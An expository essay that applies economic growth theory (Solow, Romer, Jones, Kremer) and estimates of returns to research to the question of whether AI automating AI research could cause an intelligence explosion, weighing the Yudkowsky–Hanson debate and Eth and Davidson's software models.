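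An ordinary self-compiling compiler fails this test the second time it compiles itself, because it has no further improvement to make. Whether compound interest passes depends on what counts as a comparable improvement. In Yudkowsky's example, someone starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, so the investment grows by 4 per cent a year. The process passes if a comparable improvement means another $4,000, since each one takes less time than the last. If it means another 4 per cent, the process fails, because each one takes a year.

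For AI, the natural reading is proportional. If staff and computing power are constant, less work for each doubling of capability means that each doubling takes less time, so the elasticity is above 1. Strong, sustained recursion is a much lower standard, which compound interest can meet.

However, passing the test for a while doesn't imply an explosion. Sunehag describes a program that sorts a catalogue as it searches for words, so that each search makes the next one take fewer steps. The program passes the test for as many rounds as he plans for. He also shows that the work needed for an improvement of a fixed size can't keep falling forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps of computation and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, there can be at most 999 reductions. To continue beyond that, the system has to make larger improvements or receive more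 information.

A laboratory can also speed up without passing. Sunehag notes that progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more total work, if more people and computers do the work. He therefore counts human work and machine work separately. Suppose a new model requires 600 days of human work, shared among ten people, and 20 days of computing. If the two can overlap completely, the model takes 60 days. AI agents then reduce the human work to 200 days but raise the computing to 40 days. The next model takes 40 days, even though it uses twice as much computing. Reducing the human work further would save no time.

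## What growth theory says about economies that improve themselves

Hanson complained in 2008 that economists already studied which innovations raise growth rates, and that Yudkowsky had not compared his theory with theirs. The comparison is worth making because growth theory describes the kind of economy gradualists have in mind, one that uses its products to make more products and its ideas to find more ideas. It also gives the conditions under which such an economy slows down, grows steadily or accelerates.

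### Reinvested machines and reinvested ideas

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, an economy saves part of its output as machines and buildings, uses them to produce more output, and saves part of that too. This feedback loop is weak. If the number of workers stays the same and income from machines is about a third of national income, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26 per cent, because a worker gains less from a second machine than from the first. Meanwhile, twice as many machines wear out every year. Growth from saving stops once the economy needs all its savings to replace old machines. Solow concluded that lasting growth in income per person must come from better technology, but his model assumes that technology improves at a rate that nothing people do in the model can change.

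In 1990, Paul Romer built a growth model in which technological progress comes from within the economy. Firms pay researchers to find ideas, and the researchers draw on all earlier ideas. Unlike a machine, an idea can serve any number of people at once. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) gives Romer's central equation, in which the yearly flow of new ideas is proportional to the number of researchers times the stock of ideas. Doubling the stock doubles what each researcher finds. The elasticity of progress to existing knowledge is thus exactly 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever. Romer recognised that a large stock of ideas might instead make discovery harder, in which case growth would stall, but he saw no sign of this in recent history.

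His equation also predicts that an economy with twice as many researchers grows twice as fast, but the American data contradict this. The economist Charles Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown at around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even though the number of researchers rose enormously in that time. In 1995 Jones changed the equation to fit the data.

### The research equation

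In the notation of later work, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. R is research effort, usually counted in researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive research is overall. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If so many researchers chase the same discoveries that λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · R^λ / A^β. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the percentage growth once technology has doubled.

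Romer's model is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. If β is above 0 and the number of researchers stays constant, technology's percentage growth falls towards zero. Suppose technology starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and β is 2.6, which is one estimate for the American economy. The first doubling takes about 97 years, compared with 35 at a steady 2 per cent, and the second takes about another 590. Technology still has no ceiling, unlike in Chollet's model of an AI that studies AI.

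Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. If research effort grows by n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β per cent. A country can raise n for some decades by moving people into research, but it eventually runs out of people to move, and after that research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because people inside the economy find the ideas, but population growth sets the long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model of this type in which saving more or doing more research mainly changes the level of income and has little effect on its long-run growth rate.

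Suppose a tool doubles every researcher's output once and then never improves. With λ at 1 and β at 2.6, technology ends up about 31 per cent higher than it would have been. The gain arrives over several decades, and growth then returns to its old rate. Growth stays above that rate only if tools keep multiplying research effort. Compilers and search engines may have had a one-time effect like this, which would help explain why Karpathy could not find computers in the growth figures.

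### How fast ideas have become harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, provides the best-known measurements. For a given industry or product, they divide the growth rate of the technology by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by what a skilled worker earns. The result, which they call research productivity, would stay constant over time if β were 0. In computer chips it fell steeply. Engineers kept doubling chip density about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

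Research productivity also fell in farming, in medicine and across the whole economy. In a check that used GDP per person in place of wages, American research productivity fell by 4.4 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, halving every 16 years. There were occasional exceptions, such as one of two measures for cotton, which rose in another of the checks.

For self-improvement, however, the decline per year matters less than the decline per doubling of the technology. An 18-fold increase in chip researchers is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, so each doubling of density took about a fifth of a doubling in research effort, which makes β about 0.2. For the whole economy, β was 2.6 in the check with GDP per person, so each doubling of technology took about six times as many researchers. Ideas about chips got harder to find faster per year than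 ideas in general, but far more slowly per doubling of the technology.

The data determine only the ratio of β to λ, so Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 to get a figure for β. The inverse of this ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. When growth is steady, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is about 5 for chip density and 0.4 for the economy as a whole.

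Fort and colleagues dispute what the decline means. Bloom and colleagues treat growth in output as a measure of growth in ideas, so anything else that slows the economy looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues used census records and patents from American firms between 1977 and 2021 to study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They found the familiar pattern: research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on research tended to get 2.6 per cent more patents in the early years and 4.8 per cent more by the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the part of growth unrelated to the firm's own patents fell.

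Patents cover only some ideas, and the estimates don't establish cause and effect, though counting only breakthrough patents or weighting patents by citations gave similar results. If the estimates are right, β for the whole economy is lower than 2.6, which strengthens the case for acceleration. But then something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing growth, and an AI that supplied ideas faster would not necessarily fix it.

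### When research effort grows with technology

So far R has depended on population because researchers' wages rise with income. A country that doubles its income and spends the same share on research spends twice as much, but its researchers' wages have doubled too, so it employs no more of them than before. This is one reason why companies that put their profits back into research have not kept pulling further ahead of everyone else, since the researchers they need most become more expensive as the economy grows.

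AI could change this, because better technology could directly provide more researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same computers may be able to run twice as many copies of an AI that does research. In the simplest case R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of R, with the constant factor absorbed into θ, turns the research equation into

dA/dt = θ · A^(1+λ−β)

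The elasticity of progress to the level of technology has risen from 1−β to 1+λ−β. When λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1, this elasticity exceeds 1 and growth accelerates without further outside help. Ideas still get harder to find as fast as before, and researchers still duplicate as much of each other's work, but the number of researchers now grows quickly enough to compensate.

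The table applies this to four of Bloom and colleagues' estimates, again from the check that uses GDP per person and with λ set at 1. The last two columns follow from the equation.

| Technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Elasticity with a fixed number of researchers | Elasticity if research effort rises with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 4.4% | 2.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
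| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | 2.4% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semiconductor productivity, 1975–2011 | 4.4% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 5.6% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

No technology in the table accelerates with a fixed number of researchers. If the number rose with the technology, both measures of chips would accelerate, while farming and the economy as a whole would still slow down.

The chip figures also show that the trend in computing already includes some of the effect of self-improvement. β measures the net effect of problems getting harder and better technology making researchers more productive. To that extent the gradualists are right, and adding the effect of better tools again would count it twice. But β does not include the effect of computers replacing engineers.

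The last column is based on the assumption that doubling chip density doubles the amount of research. That isn't obviously true, so the column doesn't show that chips were on the brink of an explosion. If each doubling raised research effort by only 10 per cent, the elasticity would be about 0.94 and growth would still fade. To tell whether growth would explode or fade, we need to know how much each improvement increases research, as well as β.

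Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation to AI. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The elasticity 1−β captures the direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones. They add a second loop, in which better methods produce more capable AI and more capable AI finds better methods. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of the two steps. If a 1 per cent improvement in methods makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.4 per cent, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Estimates of r for AI software vary widely, with some below 1 and others above it.

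### Population as the earlier loop

For most of human history, research effort grew along with technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains this with two assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people but leaves them no richer. The second is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention can benefit everybody once it exists. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, which allow the population to grow further. In the simplest version of the model, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so it grows faster than exponentially.

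The population record fits Kremer's model surprisingly well. His series begins a million years ago, when there were 125,000 people and the population was growing by 0.0003 per cent a year. Growth was about 0.06 per cent in the year 1, when there were 170 million people, about 0.6 per cent in 1800, when there were 900 million, and 2 per cent in 1960, when there were 3 billion. Over the whole series, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, developed technology faster, as the model predicts.

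The oldest population estimates are poor. Hanson (2000) objected that those for the period before 10,000 BC had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and cited no sources. However, Kremer got almost the same result when he used only the data after 200 BC. The fit also holds only over long periods. Kremer's figures show no population growth between AD 200 and 400, and a decline in the century of the Black Death.

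Kremer considered a rival explanation, closer to what many gradualists have in mind, in which knowledge produces more knowledge regardless of the number of people. This feedback would have to be extremely strong to reproduce the population curve. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold under this explanation, but no such increase occurred. The long acceleration seems to have come from the growing number of people who could have ideas.

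When Kremer fitted Jones's equation to both ancient and modern growth, he got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, which imply an r of 2, far above the 0.4 implied by figures for the American economy. The gap arises mostly because Kremer measured research effort by population, which was growing at 1 per cent a year in the leading economies, while Bloom and colleagues used spending on research, which grew several times faster. Growth in Kremer's model also accelerates under a weaker condition than λ > β. If land earns a third of income, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, so λ has to exceed only a third of β.

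The loop broke because technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, which raised incomes, and at high incomes parents chose smaller families. World population growth peaked in the 1960s. Ideas continued to make people richer but no longer increased the number of people who could come up with new ones. Jones mentions two ways research effort might still grow: finding the talented people whom poverty and discrimination have kept out of research, and using AI to assist or replace researchers.

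This history partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. Hanson was right that the loop is old, and over thousands of years it produced faster-than-exponential growth without a redesign of the brain or any single group doing it alone. But the step that later failed was the supply of human researchers, which AI might replace. Yudkowsky was therefore right to look for the difference in the researcher, though he emphasized quality, and in Kremer's model numbers are enough. An AI that never changed its own code could restore the old loop if companies could make more copies of it as technology improved.

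The size of the effect depends on which human work machines take over. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) examines a mild case, in which research comes to rely more on capital, such as computers, and less on people. Faster growth then pays for more capital, which speeds up research again. Growth becomes permanently faster but stays steady, because the model's assumptions rule out an explosion. The gain can be modest. In a simple version of the calculation, with λ at 1 and β at 2.6, giving half of all research to capital would raise long-run growth by about a quarter, say from 2 per cent a year to 2.5.

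*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models an economy in which AI can replace human workers in every job, including factory work. Investment then adds workers as well as machines, so the diminishing returns in Solow's model disappear. With existing ideas, doubling both machines and AI workers doubles output, so reinvesting a constant share of output makes it grow exponentially even if nobody invents anything. New ideas raise that growth rate, so growth accelerates whatever the value of β, although a high β delays the acceleration.

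Land, energy or materials could still run short, much as land did in Kremer's model. If they earned a tenth of income, λ would only have to exceed a tenth of β, and the American figures easily meet that condition. The argument's weak point is its premise that AI can do every job, which is much further from present experience than a laboratory where AI does most of the research.

### Several technologies and the money to improve them

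Using a single A for all technology also hides how progress in one technology depends on progress in others. AI research needs chips, chip design needs software, and both need money. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has two feedback loops. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

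An invented example with two sectors shows why the network matters. Suppose each doubling of AI software leads to enough extra research to produce another 0.8 of a doubling in software. Since 0.8 is less than 1, each round of improvement from this loop alone is smaller than the last. Now suppose the same doubling also produces half a doubling in chips, and each doubling in chips produces half a doubling in software. The path through chips adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05. Because that is more than 1, the two sectors together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Money from the rest of the economy would add to the total in the same way.

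In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI takes over all of software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The 5 per cent matters because even weak links in a network can push the total past the threshold.

The six-year figure deserves much less confidence than the condition for explosive growth. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict whether or when that will happen. Its trends come from years when AI companies were also hiring researchers and buying far more computing power every year, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from better research. Six years is also short compared with the time it takes to develop a new kind of chip, build a factory for it and earn back the investment.

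Bottlenecks are a further problem, as the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones had shown in 2017. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but that is a demanding condition. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that automates tasks by gathering data about them, and finds that automation is always slow in the long run. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. If it shrank in proportion to 1/t, going from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would take as long as it had taken to reach 10 per cent. Yet growth in the model still becomes explosive once the economy can also accumulate capital, while wages stagnate. Slow automation therefore need not rule out an explosion, though it makes one within six years harder to believe.

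The network also affects where an acceleration would happen. If software research can pass the threshold by itself, one company with enough computers could in principle accelerate alone. If passing it also depends on chips and income from the wider economy, the company's suppliers and customers would share in the growth, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

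## Returns on reinvested cognitive work

Jones's equation has a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Which side of it AI research lies on depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the search for the next one. Yudkowsky argued about this mostly by analogy in 2008. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made it the central question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much cognitive ability an AI, or a population of AIs, gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. The investment can go into more computers, faster ones or better algorithms.

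### From the loop to the return curve

Yudkowsky describes three positions, all of which assume that AI will work on AI. In what he calls an intelligence fizzle, each improvement takes so much more work than the last that progress dies away. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only slightly more done than one, too little to be worth paying to run them. In an intelligence combustion, AI behaves like the world economy, which reinvests its output and grows roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an intelligence explosion, the returns are high and the AI can reinvest them quickly.

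How quickly returns arrive is separate from how high they are. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, but about 0.6 per cent of these came late, from the decay of fission products. The reaction would have died out without the late neutrons, and because it depended on them, it doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

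New AI hardware takes years to design and manufacture, while a better algorithm can go into use almost at once. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI to work on its software first and to rent existing computers before it waited for new factories.

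Pointing to an earlier loop settles little in this framework, because earlier loops had very different returns. Yudkowsky lists about a dozen trends, including exponential growth in world output and a linear rise in chess ratings as computing power grew exponentially. In another, the number of scientific papers grew exponentially while yearly progress in many fields may have stayed about constant. He argues that a good theory should fit all of these trends rather than treat one as the true precedent for AI, because each describes what one process yielded for one kind of investment. For chess, such a theory would relate ratings to computing power and programmers' hours, whereas a simple trend line relates them only to the year.

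Hanson preferred the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases without reasoning about its details. Yudkowsky answered with an argument the economist Robert Lucas had made in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when governments tried to exploit it, firms and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law might shift in the same way, since it describes what engineers with human brains achieved, and AI would replace those engineers. He added that people who take the outside view choose different sets of similar cases. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and someone online chose failed prophecies of a new world.

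This criticism also applies to gradualists who choose compilers or chip design. But it doesn't offer a better theory, and Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He claimed only that returns were probably large, and gave no figure.

### What evolution, chess and chips can show

His main evidence for large returns is the evolution of the human brain. If each improvement had been ten times as hard for natural selection as the one before, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. By his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. He admits that the choice of these species is arbitrary, and nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large. He relies more on the growth of brain size, which was steady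 or slightly accelerating.

Natural selection on brains may also have grown stronger as hominids came to compete more through intelligence. In that case, the returns to each unit of selection could have fallen while brains kept growing. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that the returns can't have fallen far. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the spread takes ten times as long, so steeply falling returns would have almost stopped brain evolution.

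His second argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will respond to more efficient light bulbs by spending less on lighting. Similarly, if hominids had already been clever enough for their purposes, better-organised brains would have led to smaller brains that did the same work. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better organisation must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

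This is reasonable evidence against the claim that every step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, because evolution selects for reproduction, not the ability to design minds. Part of the human advantage over chimpanzees also comes from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already crossed all such thresholds, but the fossil record can't show whether any remain.

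In chess, we can separate the returns to hardware from the returns to software. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. Better methods therefore brought large gains in a field famous for diminishing returns to hardware. The comparison doesn't count the programmers' hours, so we can't calculate how fast the returns to their work fell. It also doesn't include any reinvestment, because neither program could write a better chess program.

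Chips are the best measured of the three. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips grew faster. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why his graph showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky saw no reason why chips should get harder to improve at exactly the rate their designers got better. A mind running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it absurd to expect such minds to need 18 months for each new generation of chips.

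### Researchers who run on their own chips

Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months when humans do the research. Now suppose the researchers are programs that run on the chips they design, so doubling chip speed doubles the speed of their work. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second takes another 18 months of the researchers' time, but only 9 calendar months. The third takes 4.5 calendar months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 36 months in total. This assumes that the researchers move to faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If they upgraded continuously, the total would be about 26 months.

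The calculation treats 18 months as the time a fixed research staff needs for each doubling of chip density, but the historical staff kept growing. Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold rise in research effort took place over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 1.15 times as much research as the last. If the number of researchers stays fixed and their speed doubles whenever chip density does, each doubling takes 1.15/2, or 0.575, times as long as the one before. The table gives the results for this and other rates of increasing difficulty.

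| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 36 months |
| 1.15 times | 18 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 42 months |
| 1.5 times | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 72 months |
| 2 times | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | no limit |
| 3 times | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | no limit |

If chip research keeps getting harder at the historical rate, the added difficulty causes a delay of only about six months. Progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last. Over the 21 doublings, research effort would have had to rise more than two-million-fold for that to happen, but it rose 18-fold.

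The example is much less convincing as a forecast. Bloom and colleagues measured how many transistors fit on a chip, not how fast a mind could run on it. Single-processor speed stopped following its old trend in about 2004, so the researchers would have to be programs that can think on many processors at once. The 2008 version in *Sustained Strong Recursion* also assumes that the entire economy runs at the speed of the chips, including customers, investors and factory robots. If building and testing each generation took a fixed 12 months and only the other 6 months were thinking time, the first doublings would take 18, 15 and 13.5 months, and no doubling would take less than 12.

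Yudkowsky considered what would happen if chips stopped improving in 2020 and the next breakthrough required ten years of research at human speed. Researchers who started at human speed in 2008 would have doubled their speed eight times by then, making them 256 times as fast, so they would finish the work in about two weeks. Hanson commented that the model was "extremely stark" and lacked the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that it was unrealistic. The model also leaves out researchers more intelligent than humans, which he considered the interesting part of the problem.

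The example exposes an assumption behind extrapolating Moore's law. The record fits equally well with chips doubling every 18 calendar months and with chips doubling after every 18 months of thinking and experimenting by researchers. The two claims make the same predictions as long as all researchers think at human speed. A gradualist who extends the trend by the calendar is therefore assuming the first claim, just as Yudkowsky assumed the second.

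### The threshold for software

Software research needs no chip factories, so its rounds can be much shorter. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They begin with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

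After the first doubling, the model has two researchers, who each write one paper a month. If the second doubling requires six papers, it takes three months. The third then requires 18 papers and takes four researchers 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over one, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether it gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

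The returns to research, r, put this into a single number. Let C be all the research on AI software ever done and S the level of the software. Since r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of C, S is proportional to C^r, and doubling S requires multiplying C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

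2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1, and progress accelerates, exactly when r is greater than 1, which is the same threshold that Jones's equation gives. The chip example follows the same formula. Its 1.15 is about 2^(1/5), so r is about 5.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect of r with an example in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and any number of doublings would take less than three months in total if r never fell. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These figures don't account for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once. Including that duplication would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

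Software progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined. If r were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, the second about a year and a half, and the third about one year. A gradualist could therefore be right that the loop can't sustain its own acceleration and still be surprised by how fast progress is at first.

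The strength of the returns also affects whether one project pulls ahead. Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't leave all the others behind, and answered that ideas spread across borders. China grew faster than Australia because it could easily import what others had already learned. He thought that high enough returns would let one AI project get too far ahead to catch before its ideas spread. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their work, which made him somewhat more willing to believe that many projects might advance together.

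### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research. If the computing needed for a task halves every 9 months while cumulative research doubles every 13, r is about 1.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys more careful ways to fit Jones's equation and applies them to cases including software. The table gives the paper's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them.

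| Field | What became more efficient | Usually based on deep learning? | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | use of computing power in training | yes | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | use of data in training | yes | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | the solving algorithm | no | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | the solving algorithm | no | 1.1 |
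| Computer chess | the playing algorithm | no | 0.8 |

Computer vision is the closest of these to language models, but its estimate of r is very uncertain. The 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best case in the table could lie on either side of the threshold. For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which put r at least as high as in vision.

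They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they say to take with "an especially large grain of salt". For comparison, they cite estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware.

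Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate for AI software. Techniques applied after the main training and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might each double r. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They base the first adjustment partly on an informal estimate by Anthropic and the second on judgement, so most of this range comes from reasoning about what the data leave out. The data also mostly cover the compute needed to train a model, whereas the argument depends on the compute needed to run one. OpenAI found that the two fell at nearly the same rate in image recognition, halving every 16 and 15 months respectively, but this result covers only one field.

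The research input is even harder to measure. For computer vision, the analysts counted people who had written papers that touched on both vision and deep learning. Many of these people may have contributed nothing to efficiency, and the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew. If useful research grew twice as fast as this count, the true r would be 0.7 instead of 1.4. If it grew half as fast, r would be 2.8. Errors of this size are quite ordinary for such data, and they can reverse the conclusion.

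Counting authors also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which grew rapidly in the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from this added computing power. According to a summary of the forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this cuts the effective returns to about a third and puts them below 1. One proposed experiment would measure the effect directly by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

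Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall, because a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of programs, and one of those is the best. Eth and Davidson estimate how far away the limit might be by comparing AI with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and takes about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, to become a productive adult, its "training" takes 10^24 operations. The largest AI models in early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many. Matching the brain would take between six and seven more doublings of training efficiency, and the brain is probably not the best possible design. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took millions of years to produce.

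The size of this gap affects how long an acceleration could last, even if r starts above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) take an intermediate view. They expect a significant extra acceleration around the time AI overtakes the best humans in broad areas of science and engineering, but say their results depend heavily on guesswork.

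### Diminishing returns and the proportionality thesis

Philosophers have debated the returns on reinvested cognitive work in terms of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Chalmers answered the worry about diminishing returns by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities is small on any scale that also includes mice, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. If small differences matter this much, a 10 per cent gain might lead to a further gain of more than 10 per cent.

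Thorstad objects that this comparison covers only a narrow range of ability. Even if it shows high returns near the human level, Good's argument holds only if they continue through many generations of machines, each further from anything we have observed. He thinks returns usually fall. Ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip research, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvements in what computers can do. Because the claim that growth will keep accelerating is so strong, he puts the burden of proof on those who make it.

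The Turing example is indeed weak. Turing drew on a century of mathematical logic and worked when the theory of computing was nearly empty, so his success partly reflects how many important discoveries were still available. But Thorstad's evidence from chips supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. The 18-fold rise in research effort, the same figure that gives 42 months in the chip example, shows that returns diminish, which everyone who uses Jones's equation already assumes. It also shows that returns diminished slowly enough for research to have accelerated if the researchers had sped up with the chips. To rule out an explosion, returns have to fall faster than AI adds to the research effort. The figures for the American economy as a whole meet that condition, with an r of about 0.4, but most software estimates do not.

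Linear improvements are also ambiguous evidence, as they were in Felten's chess example, because a test score doesn't measure how much a better model speeds up research.

Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks how long high returns would last. Making software a thousand times as efficient takes about ten doublings. Computer vision software went through about 13 between 2012 and 2022, so there is a precedent, but researchers' computing power also grew greatly over that period. In Eth and Davidson's simplest model, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency provides a thousand times as many researchers but doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Yudkowsky himself thought that adding more minds was less useful than making them larger or faster, and much less useful than designing them better. If he is right, an r above 1 could make research accelerate for years without producing the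 vastly superior machine in Chalmers's argument. Building that machine would also require AI researchers to find better designs for minds, and neither the chip record nor the estimates of r measure how hard those are to find.

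## Researchers that can be copied

The acceleration in Eth and Davidson's simplest model comes entirely from running more AI researchers on the same computers. No firm can expand its human staff this way, because a new researcher needs more than twenty years of growing up and education, and hiring one usually takes that person away from other work. An AI developer with a program that can do research can start a second copy as soon as it has a free computer, and the copy begins with everything the first learned in training.

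### An idea both sides accepted

Ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson announced a growth model in which machines could do people's jobs (*Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, 1998). In a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ordinary computers help workers, and intelligent machines count as workers. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so the labour force grows only through births. Once computers are cheap enough that a machine worker earns as much as any other computer would, investors build as many machine workers as the economy has work for.

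Hanson chose what he considered cautious values, such as human population growth of 1.5 per cent a year and computer prices that halve every two years. In his model, world output doubles every 16 years without machine workers. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep a fifth of labour's former role, perhaps because some customers insist on human service, output still doubles every 27 months.

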